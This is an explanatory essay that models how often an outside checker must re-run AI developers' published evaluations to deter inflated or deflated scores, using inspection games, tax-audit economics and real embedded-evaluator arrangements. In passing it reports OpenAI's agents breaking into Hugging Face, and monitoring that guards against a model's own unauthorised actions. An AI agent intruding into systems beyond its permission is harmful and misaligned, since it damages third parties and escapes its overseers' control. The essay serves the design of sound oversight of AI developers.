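# How often AI evaluations must be re-run to deter misreporting: inspection game and audit-probability models

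## What is an inspection game, and what does re-running an AI evaluation check?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable systems test their own models and publish the results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a model that proves very capable at hacking or biology may get extra safeguards, and one that misbehaves may come out late. So a company has a stake in the results it reports. An outside body can repeat only some of the tests, and it has to decide how many to repeat, and which, so that a company wouldn't benefit from a false report. Game theorists have studied such problems, called inspection games, since the 1960s. Economists have studied a closely related problem, the auditing of tax returns.

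### A reported score and its rerun

In a made-up example, a company, the *developer*, wants to measure how well its new model can break into computer systems. It picks one saved version of the model and a set of test items, say 400 hacking exercises. It fixes the instructions, the software tools the model may use, and the number of attempts. It also chooses a scoring rule, such as a program that looks for a password that only a successful break-in reveals. The model solves 120 exercises, so the developer reports a score of 30%, typically in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

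The outside body is the *checker*. In a *rerun*, the checker tests the same version of the model on the same items with the same setup, scores the answers itself and compares its score with the reported one. The two scores will seldom match exactly even if everybody is honest, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may fail an item it solved earlier. The checker therefore has to set a threshold for how large a gap is suspicious, and it *flags* any result whose gap exceeds that threshold.

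A rerun checks whether the developer's procedure produces the score the developer reported. A *misreport* is a score the developer knows is false. It is called *inflation* if the reported score is higher than the true one and *deflation* if it is lower. A bug in the scoring program is not a misreport, though a rerun may well reveal it.

Re-running an evaluation does not check whether the test was any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. A rerun has the same weakness. It also misses whatever the developer never reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, describes two errors. In portfolio blindness, the auditor finds the flagship product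 in good order but never sees a riskier internal model. In configuration drift, the model stays the same but the developer later gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so a correct score no longer describes the product in use.

Re-running everything would cost too much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months and reproducing only a sample of a company's internal evaluations would cost around $1 million or more, though they call this estimate very uncertain. The supply of skilled people may be a tighter limit than money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site. They had six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and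 had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. This was an incident investigation, not a rerun, but reruns would draw on the same small pool of specialists.

Checking nothing also has risks. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety. The case is a reason not to build a system in which a company risks nothing by misreporting, though it is not evidence that AI developers misreport.

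### Players, moves and payoffs

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which one party, the inspectorate, verifies that another party, the operator, follows agreed rules that the operator may have an interest in breaking. The inspectorate has limited resources and can verify only part of what the operator does. In AI evaluations, the checker is the inspectorate and the developer is the operator.

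Ticket inspection on a tram has the same structure. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60, and inspectors check one ride in twenty. When a passenger shows last week's ticket, inspectors accept it one time in ten. Once in 200 checks, they fine a passenger who paid but whose ticket has faded. Each of these five quantities has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Quantity | On the tram | In an AI evaluation |
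|---|---|---|
| Rerun probability, *p* | Chance that an inspector checks a given ride: 1 in 20 | Chance that the checker re-runs a given reported result |
| Detection power, *d* | Chance that a check exposes a passenger without a valid ticket: 9 in 10 | Chance that a rerun flags a misreported result |
| False-alarm rate, *α* | Chance that a check ends in a fine for a passenger who paid: 1 in 200 | Chance that a rerun flags an honestly reported result |
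| Gain, *G* | The €3 saved | What the developer gets from a misreport that escapes, measured against honest reporting |
| Penalty, *F* | The €60 fine, and the embarrassment | Everything the developer loses when the checker flags a result, beyond the gain itself: fines, lost trust, a delayed release |

On each ride, the fare dodger's risk of a fine is *p* times *d*, here 4.5%, while the honest passenger's is *p* times *α*, or one in 4,000.

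In the simplest version of the game, the developer either reports honestly or misreports, and the checker either re-runs the result or leaves it alone. If the checker leaves it alone, the developer gets zero for an honest report and *G* for a misreport. If the checker re-runs a misreport, the developer loses *F* with probability *d* and gains *G* with probability 1 − *d*. If the checker re-runs an honest report, the developer loses *F* with probability *α* and otherwise gets zero. The checker pays for every rerun and suffers some harm from every misreport that gets through. It is also harmed by false alarms, because they accuse an honest company.

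The two sides' payoffs therefore don't mirror each other, which affects what the checker has to know. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger, the game theorist Akira Okada separates technical parameters from political ones. If the inspectorate assumes a violation will happen and only wants to catch it early, it can work out the best plan from technical parameters such as detection probabilities. To deter the violation, it also needs the political parameters, which are what each side stands to gain and lose. For reruns, *d* and *α* are technical, and a checker can estimate them by experiment. *G* and *F* depend on markets, laws and reputations, and can't be estimated that way.

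Neither player can safely settle on one fixed move. If the checker always re-ran evaluations, the developer would report honestly and the reruns would waste money. A checker who wanted to save money would then stop, and the developer would again benefit from misreporting. The usual solution is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with set probabilities, such as re-running one result in eight by lottery. The choice must be random because passengers who know that inspectors ride only on Mondays can skip buying tickets on other days.

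The *threshold rerun probability* is the lowest *p* at which misreporting is no longer worthwhile, given *d*, *α*, *G* and *F*. *Commitment*, also called inspector leadership, means that the checker announces its rerun probability first and must then stick to it.

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control by intent. A factory that tests a sample of its light bulbs faces random faults and no adversary. Avenhaus and Krieger also exclude search problems, such as a submarine evading a destroyer, because the hidden party breaks no rule. A programme that re-runs AI evaluations faces both random faults and strategic ones. Scoring bugs can occur in any evaluation, so a small sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are. But a developer who misreports will do so where it expects no rerun, so a clean record from a predictable sample is very little evidence of honest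 reporting.

### Two lines of origin

Research on inspection games for arms control began in the Cold War. In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher wrote a RAND Corporation memorandum on sampling inspection under arms control agreements. In his model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are opportunities for a violation, and the other side chooses when to violate. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied the inspector's problem without assuming that one side's loss is the other's gain, and showed that an inspector can do better by announcing its strategy. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces how the field then changed with the treaties. Until about 1968, research dealt with a nuclear test ban and gave less attention to measurement error. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came next, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks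 that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a state's books with physical measurements, which are never exact, so the games had to include statistics. From 1985 on, missile and chemical weapons treaties, and perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea, drew attention to the politics of verification. The closest equivalent to re-running an AI evaluation in this literature is data verification, in which an inspector re-measures part of what an operator has reported. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey that also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, solves this model and one other.

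The other line of work comes from economics. Gary Becker's "Crime and Punishment" (1968) treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to taxes in "Income Tax Evasion" (1972). Their taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing the probability of an audit and that undeclared income, if found, costs more than the tax would have. Unlike Dresher's violator, the taxpayer also chooses how much to misreport, as a developer can with an evaluation score. But in the basic model the audit probability is given, not chosen by an inspector who reasons about the taxpayer. Nobody appears to have published a model of re-running developers' evaluations, so both lines of work apply to them only by analogy.

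### Who can re-run an evaluation today

Government institutes can rerun developers' evaluations to some extent. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and a few of these collaborations have included access to internal documents and the model's written-out reasoning. Private testers work under contract with the developers. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access, under confidential contracts, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of work that used non-public information. A tester with ordinary access can ask the public product the same questions, but can't confirm that it is the version the developer tested or switch off its filters, and so can't perform a rerun in the strict sense.

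That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and that no standards exist yet for what they may see or how they should report it. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an external auditor or evaluator.

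The two companies' approaches have since diverged. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. No other evaluator has these terms so far. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the scheme has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

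On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce has the task closest to a rerun, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce staff may read selected evaluations and many past transcripts, and may run some of their own tests on a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

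Critics immediately said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, called the access limited. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so there is little left to dispute on that point.

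These conditions fix some of the game's quantities before the checker makes any choice. For an evaluation that OpenAI doesn't open to Transluce, *p* is zero. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results on internal-only models, so a flag on one of those models reaches a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public, and *F* then includes little of the lost trust that a public flag would cause. METR's position at Anthropic looks better on both access and publication, though six people can re-run only a limited number of evaluations.

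### How far an audit relies on the developer's word

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a scale for comparing such arrangements, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are what they considered feasible as of January 2026.

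| Level | Length and rough cost | Reliance on the developer's word | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Heavy: auditors take the company's statements largely at face value | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
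| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Small: auditors may examine anything, but assume that their monitoring works as intended | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Close to none: the methods aim to expose deliberate deception, down to checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

Reruns begin at AAL-2, where auditors reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations to verify that the company ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose sloppiness and the cherry-picking of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud. An inspection game, by contrast, assumes the developer will deceive if it benefits from doing so. Drawing the sample by lottery after the developer has reported closes part of this gap, because the developer can't confine its misreports to evaluations it knows won't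 be checked, and the sample is representative by construction. The lottery doesn't help if the developer hands over a different model for the rerun, which lowers *d*. The checks Brundage and colleagues propose at AAL-2 cover only part of this problem, because they compare the audited model with the one on the market, which may not be the one that produced the reported score.

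## What rerun probability makes a false report unprofitable?

A lottery deters misreporting only if it picks results for rerunning often enough. We can find the required probability by comparing a developer's expected gain from a false report with its expected gain from an honest one. The algebra comes from the economics of tax enforcement, and the amounts in the example are made up.

### The basic threshold

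Suppose for now that reruns never flag an honest result, so an honest report is worth exactly zero to the developer. A misreport ends in a flag with probability *pd*, and the developer then gains nothing and loses *F*. On average, the misreport is worth

(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF*.

The developer has no reason to misreport if this is zero or less, that is, if *G* ≤ *pd*(*G* + *F*). Dividing by *d*(*G* + *F*) gives the threshold rerun probability:

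*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

If a developer gains $10 million from a misreport that goes unflagged and loses $90 million from one that is flagged, and a rerun exposes 80% of misreports, then *G* = 10, *F* = 90 and *d* = 0.8. The threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 100), or 12.5%. A checker that re-runs one result in eight flags one misreport in ten. The developer then gains $10 million from nine of every ten misreports and loses $90 million on the other, so on average it breaks even.

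This assumes that a flag wipes out the gain, as it would if the checker finished before the model went on sale. But if a false score helps to sell a model in March and the flag comes in September, the developer keeps what it earned over the summer. The misreport is then worth *G* − *pdF*, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *G* / (*dF*),

which is 13.9% in the example. For a developer that keeps part of the gain, the threshold lies somewhere between the two.

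### Adding false alarms

Real reruns sometimes flag honest results. An honest report is then worth −*pαF* rather than zero, and a misreport only has to beat that. If a flag wipes out the gain, the condition is (1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF* ≤ −*pαF*, which gives

*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*) − *αF*).

If the developer keeps the gain, it is

*p* ≥ *G* / ((*d* − *α*)*F*).

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two thresholds in the example rise only slightly, to 13.2% and 14.8%, but an honest developer now loses an average of about $600,000 on every result it reports. In the last formula, *d* and *α* appear only as the difference between them, so a rerun that flags honest and false results equally often gives a developer no reason to be honest, however often the checker performs it.

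The same formulas apply to the tram. With a €3 ticket and a €60 fine, the inspectors would have to check between 5.3% and 5.6% of rides, depending on whether a fare dodger must also buy the ticket. They check 5%, so dodging is still slightly profitable.

The table shows the example with one input changed at a time. "None" means misreporting would stay profitable even if the checker re-ran every result.

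| Change to the example | Loses the gain, *α* = 0 | Keeps the gain, *α* = 0 | Loses the gain, *α* = 0.05 | Keeps the gain, *α* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| *G* = 20 | 22.7% | 27.8% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| *G* = 90 | 62.5% | None | 64.5% | None |
| *F* = 45 | 22.7% | 27.8% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| *F* = 180 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| *d* = 0.4 | 25.0% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
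| *d* = 0.1 | 100% | None | None | None |

All four thresholds depend on *G* and *F* only through their ratio, so doubling the gain has the same effect as halving the penalty. The checker needs to know how many times larger the penalty is than the gain, not the dollar amount of either, but this ratio is still hard to estimate.

No rerun probability is high enough to deter misreporting when *G* exceeds *d*(*G* + *F*) − *αF*, or (*d* − *α*)*F* if the developer keeps the gain. In the example, if there are no false alarms, this happens when the penalty is below $2.5 million, or below $12.5 million if the developer keeps the gain. If a flagged developer only has to correct its score and suffers no other harm, *F* is zero, and misreporting stays profitable unless the checker re-runs every evaluation, catches every misreport and does so in time to wipe out the gain.

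The table also treats the inputs as independent, which they may not be. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, model taxpayers who can put effort into hiding their income. In their model, higher fines and better audits give taxpayers more reason to hide income, which lowers the chance of detection. If doubling *F* to 180 led the developer to disguise its misreports so well that *d* dropped to 0.4, the threshold would be 13.2%, slightly higher than before the fine doubled.

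### Why the checker needs a margin

At exactly the threshold, the developer is indifferent between honesty and misreporting. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which an agency's payoff depends heavily on what indifferent applicants do. Half of all applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 gains 1, and pays a penalty of 4 if the agency audits the claim. An audit costs the agency 1 and always exposes a lie, so the threshold is one quarter. All the applicants who qualify for 1 lie if the audit probability is below one quarter, and none do if it is above. At exactly one quarter they may do either, and the paper assumes they do whatever is worst for the agency. The agency's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.9 if it audits very slightly more often.

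The sudden drop comes partly from the assumption that all low applicants are alike. Developers with different gains and penalties would not all start misreporting at the same rerun probability. Still, a checker that relies on its best estimate of the threshold takes a considerable risk. If it re-runs 15% of results because it believes *F* is 90, but *F* is really 60, the true threshold is 17.9% and misreporting is profitable.

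### The tax models behind the formula

In Allingham and Sandmo's tax model, a taxpayer who hides a dollar saves the tax rate, *t*, if the tax office doesn't find it, and owes the tax plus a penalty, *θ*, if it does. Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1999), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, write the expected payoff from hiding a dollar as (1 − *p*)*t* − *pθ*. This is the basic formula for reruns, with *t* as the gain and *θ* as the penalty, but the tax model's *p* is the chance of detection, so it corresponds to *pd* here.

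Sandmo's later paper *An Evasive Topic* counts the unpaid tax as part of the penalty. His taxpayer evades if *t* > *pθ*, which has the same form as the condition for a developer that keeps its gain. Only the definition of the penalty has changed, so the taxpayer's incentives are the same. A checker estimating *F* also has to make sure the estimate doesn't already include the lost gain. In the running example, a flag costs the developer $100 million including the lost gain. Using that figure as *F* in the basic formula would count the gain twice and give a required rerun probability of 11.4% instead of 12.5%.

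Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected the model in 1974. Allingham and Sandmo had made the penalty proportional to the hidden income, but in many countries it is proportional to the evaded tax. If *t* is the tax rate, *p* the chance of detection and *θ* the penalty per dollar of evaded tax, the average payoff from hiding a dollar of income is (1 − *p*)*t* − *pθt*, or *t*(1 − *p*(1 + *θ*)). The tax rate multiplies the whole expression, so it can't change the sign. A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore evades unless *p*(1 + *θ*) reaches 1. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, so that a caught evader pays twice the tax, the chance of detection must be at least one half to deter evasion.

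A penalty proportional to the gain therefore makes the rerun threshold independent of the gain. If *F* is always nine times *G*, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%, whether the developer stands to gain $10 million or $1 billion. With a fixed penalty of $90 million, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 22.7% when the gain doubles from $10 million to $20 million. Both kinds of penalty exist. Das and colleagues mention China's export controls, which carry fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover, and Virginia's toll roads, where evaders owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. A proportional penalty like China's would suit a checker that can't estimate *G*. But much of a developer's penalty is lost trust, which no law can set at a multiple of the gain.

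The tax model, taken literally, predicts far too much evasion. Slemrod and Yitzhaki put the share of US tax returns audited at about 0.015 and the ordinary civil penalty at about 0.2, so *p*(1 + *θ*) is 0.018 and nearly everyone should cheat. Sandmo offers several reasons why they don't, including that employers report wages directly to the tax office, which makes hiding them pointless, and that many people overestimate the chance of an audit.

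Others may have a conscience, which Sandmo represents as a cost of lying that the taxpayer bears even if nobody finds out. For a developer, the equivalent might be the difficulty of getting engineers to go along with a false score. If this cost is *c*, the basic threshold falls to (*G* − *c*) / (*d*(*G* + *F*)), which is 7.5% in the example when *c* is $4 million. A checker could hardly measure *c*, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Social stigma, by contrast, follows only from discovery, and for a developer it is already part of *F*.

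### Small misreports and risk aversion

The thresholds so far apply to a single misreport of a given size. In the basic tax model, a risk-neutral taxpayer hides either everything or nothing, because every hidden dollar has the same expected payoff. Slemrod and Yitzhaki point out that if larger evasion is easier to detect, the taxpayer stops at the amount where the rising chance of detection cancels the gain from hiding one more dollar.

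A developer that can choose the size of its misreport may find a small one profitable when a large one isn't. Suppose that each percentage point of inflation is worth $1 million and adds 0.08 to the detection power, *d*. The running example is then a ten-point inflation, which breaks even at a rerun probability of 12.5%. At the same rerun probability, a five-point inflation has a *d* of 0.4 and a 5% chance of being flagged, so its expected profit is 0.95 × $5 million − 0.05 × $90 million, or $250,000. To make every size of misreport unprofitable, the checker has to re-run 13.9% of results. This is the same figure as for a developer that keeps its gain when flagged, because the gain from a very small misreport is so small that losing it adds almost nothing to the deterrent. If small misreports are even harder to detect than this linear relationship assumes, the checker has to re-run more than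 13.9%.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe another way a risk-neutral taxpayer can come to evade only part of their tax. If wages are easy to check and moonlighting income is hard to check, the taxpayer declares all of the wages and none of the moonlighting income. A developer could likewise report honestly on evaluations the checker can access and falsely on the rest. A rerun probability averaged over all evaluations would hide this.

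Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer is risk averse, which means that he prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion reduces the amount he hides, but it doesn't affect whether he hides anything. Sandmo shows that the condition for evading, *t* > *pθ*, is the same for any degree of risk aversion. This is because the risk shrinks faster than the average return as the amount hidden gets smaller.

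If the developer can't choose the size of its misreport, risk aversion lowers the threshold. Suppose the owners of the company in the running example value wealth logarithmically, a common textbook assumption under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. If the company is worth $100 million, a $90 million loss would nearly ruin it, and a rerun probability of 5.0% is enough to deter a false report. If it is worth $1 billion, the threshold is 11.9%, close to the risk-neutral 12.5%. Risk aversion therefore hardly matters for a company much larger than the penalty, and a checker that ignores it will rerun evaluations more often than necessary, not too rarely. The exception is a company near bankruptcy, which may gamble because it can't lose money it doesn't have.

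### Which reports to re-run

A checker sees the reported score before deciding whether to re-run the evaluation, so it can let the rerun probability *p* depend on that score. Economists have studied how auditors should use such information in several settings, and they agree that audits should target the reports that favour the person making them.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who finances a project whose return only the firm can see, unless the investor pays to verify it. The payment must be the same for every report the investor doesn't verify, because otherwise the firm would always choose the report that requires the smallest payment. So the best contract without randomness sets a fixed payment, and the investor verifies only when the firm reports a low return. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender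 examines a borrower's accounts only if the borrower defaults.

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, applied the idea to taxes by comparing audits at a uniform random rate with a cutoff rule, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. The cutoff rule does at least as well, and if taxes and fines are lump sums, it is the cheapest policy that makes people report truthfully. Under this rule, the only people who face an audit are those with no incentive to lie, as Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* (1986) pointed out. The audits bring in no extra money, but the tax office must still do them because otherwise richer taxpayers would start reporting low incomes.

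*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) gives the general principle for a collector who doesn't know how much people own. In an efficient scheme, the collector never audits a report that nobody would want to make falsely. The audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, and the highest report is never worth auditing.

Which scores favour a developer depends on the test. A low score on a hacking test may spare the developer extra safeguards, so low scores should be re-run. High scores are more suspect when the developer uses the test for advertising. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a setting like the advertising case, in which everyone wants as large a share of some good as possible and the auditor can examine only a few of them. Its solution includes random audits of claims above a cutoff.

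In a hypothetical hacking test, a high score delays the release, a medium score means extra safeguards, and a low score has no consequences. Compared with a high report, a medium report is worth $4 million more to the developer and a low report $10 million more, and the developer keeps its gain after a flag. With *F* = 90 and *d* = 0.8, the checker has to re-run 13.9% of low scores, 5.6% of medium scores and no high scores. If a third of honest results fall in each band, it re-runs 6.5% of all results. A uniform rate would have to be 13.9%, so varying the rate by band cuts the number of re-runs by more than half.

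The drawback is that developers of weak models get most of the reruns and false alarms, although they have done nothing wrong. Border and Sobel address a similar objection, that audits fall mostly on the poor. They reply that low reports, not low wealth, trigger audits, and that an authority can also use what it already knows about a person, such as their occupation, and audit reports that are low for that group. A checker could similarly look for hacking scores that are low for a model with strong results in ordinary programming.

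### Certain or random reruns

Under both Townsend's contract and Reinganum and Wilde's cutoff rule, some reports are always audited. But Townsend also found that random verification can be better for both sides, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". This doesn't contradict Reinganum and Wilde, who compared their rule with random audits that have the same probability for every report. Random audits whose probability depends on the report can do better than both.

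Border and Sobel's example has three levels of wealth. An audit costs 1, and a liar who is audited loses everything. The collector's best scheme is as follows.

| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | One quarter | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | One quarter | 2.2 | None | Not applicable |

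A person with wealth 2 who reports it honestly has a one-in-five chance of being audited and getting everything back, and otherwise pays it all, so they keep 0.4 on average. If they claimed to have only 1, they would have a 40% chance of keeping 1, which also averages 0.4, so lying brings no advantage. The collector is left with 1.1 per person after paying for the audits. If it had to either always or never audit a given report, it could get at most 1 per person. It could do this by auditing everyone who reports 1 and demanding 2 from everyone else, which raises 1.5 per person and costs 0.5.

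The deterrence formula explains the difference. When audits are certain, a person with wealth 2 who owes 2 has nothing left after paying, so the penalty for lying is zero and only an audit probability of 1 deters it. The refund gives honest people an average of 0.4, which they would forfeit by lying. This reduces the gain from a successful lie to 0.6 and raises the penalty to 0.4, so the threshold falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), the 60% in the table.

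A developer with a good reputation already has something to lose if it is caught misreporting. With a penalty of $90 million, re-running the hacking test for 13.9% of low scores is enough to make misreporting unprofitable, and re-running it for all of them would cost about seven times as much. A reward for confirmed results could lower the threshold further. If every developer whose result passes a rerun receives a reward *R*, including those whose misreports the rerun fails to detect, the basic threshold becomes *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F* + *R*)). A reward worth $20 million, perhaps in the form of a quicker release, would reduce it from 12.5% to 10.4%.

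Border and Sobel assume risk-neutral taxpayers and error-free audits. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits can also be best when the reporting side is risk averse. Whether audit probabilities always fall with wealth in that case was still an open question when Border and Sobel wrote. Border and Sobel think rewards for honesty may still be useful when audits are imperfect, but they don't model this case.

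The reward doesn't have to be money, either. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) considers a regulator that cannot pay or fine a polluting firm and can only set its emissions standard. The best policy is to inspect some firms at random and give them a looser standard if the inspection confirms their report. This only works if the regulator can commit in advance to both the inspections and the standards. Otherwise, in the equilibrium it prefers, the regulator inspects each firm either with certainty or not at all.

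Das and colleagues give a general algorithm for setting audit probabilities that depend on the report. It makes the most tempting false reports equally attractive, as both false reports are in the three-band example. But it maximises the auditor's payoff, so it may leave some lies profitable if deterring them would reduce that payoff. On the hacking test, this could mean re-running 9.7% of low scores and 1.4% of medium ones. Developers whose models belong in either of these bands would still report honestly, but a developer with a high-scoring model could expect to gain $3 million by misreporting. The false reports would then come from exactly the models the test is meant to find. A checker concerned with safety would have to give those misreports a very large weight in its payoff, or insist on the full thresholds.

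Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, an auditor does no better by adjusting its probabilities after seeing how many people made each report than by fixing them in advance. One assumption is that there are so many applicants that no single report changes the overall pattern. That is reasonable for a benefits agency with thousands of claims, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so one developer's report could change the pattern noticeably.

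## What does a developer gain by inflating or deflating a result?

So far *G*, the gain from a misreport that the checker doesn't catch, has been a made-up number. To estimate it, a checker has to know which way the developer wants to move the score and who reacts to the score.

### Two payoff curves

A developer may inflate a capability score to attract customers and investors. It may also inflate a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests its model refuses, to reassure buyers or win approval for a release. Buyers compare scores, so the developer gains a little with each extra point. If each point is worth *v*, a developer that reports a score of *r* when the true score is *s* gains roughly *v*(*r* − *s*). The gain isn't perfectly linear, because the point that lifts a model past its closest rival is probably worth more than the one after it.

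Unlike inflation, deflating a dangerous-capability score helps a developer only if the reported score falls below a *trigger*, the level at which a law or the company's own policy requires safeguards, a delay or a restricted release. Suppose the trigger is 50% and the true score is 52%. The developer gains nothing by reporting 51%, but avoids everything the trigger requires by reporting 49%. Reporting 30% gains it no more than reporting 49%.

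The table compares the two curves, with inflation worth $1 million a point and the trigger costing the developer $10 million.

| Size of the misreport | Gain from inflation | Gain from deflation, true score 52% | Gain from deflation, true score 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $1 million | None | None |
| 3 points | $3 million | $10 million | None |
| 10 points | $10 million | $10 million | None |
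| 11 points | $11 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 20 points | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Deflation is hardest to deter when a model scores just above the trigger, because a small lie then earns the developer the full amount, and small lies are the hardest to catch. If each point of misreporting adds 0.08 to the detection power, as in the earlier example, and the penalty is $90 million, the checker has to re-run 13.4% of results to deter a three-point inflation but 41.7% to deter a three-point deflation.

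How a developer's gain changes with the size of the misreport depends on how the reward works, and the direction of the misreport is only a rough guide to that. If a regulator approves every model that refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, a developer wins approval by inflating a refusal rate from 94% to 95% and gains nothing more by inflating it further.

Real triggers are also less sharp than a cutoff on a single score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judges this from several benchmarks and experts'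 assessments, so one lower score would only make the rating less likely. If deflating one test cut the chance of a Critical rating from 80% to 50%, and the rating cost the developer $10 million, the deflation would be worth $3 million. The developer's payoff therefore changes gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold, and it changes fastest where the evaluators are most unsure.

### The cost of an honest high result

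GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI published this result itself, so the case gives an idea of what a developer loses by honestly reporting a high score.

OpenAI began restricting work on Astra before the model was rated. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. Under a policy this cautious, a developer that wanted to avoid such restrictions would need a score low enough to rule out the Critical level, and a score slightly below the threshold might not be enough.

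On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It planned to make the model widely available soon, but to give the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers at first, and then to more security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra came out two days later. OpenAI now monitors every use in which the model operates tools, which has a "significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The safeguards also affect ordinary customers, because they sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

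OpenAI also paused certain training runs for two weeks that summer, but a lower hacking score for Astra wouldn't have prevented the pause. OpenAI paused the runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident in which Astra played no part. It is less clear how much of the monitoring resulted from Astra's score, since it guards against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as against hackers, and OpenAI might have introduced some of it anyway.

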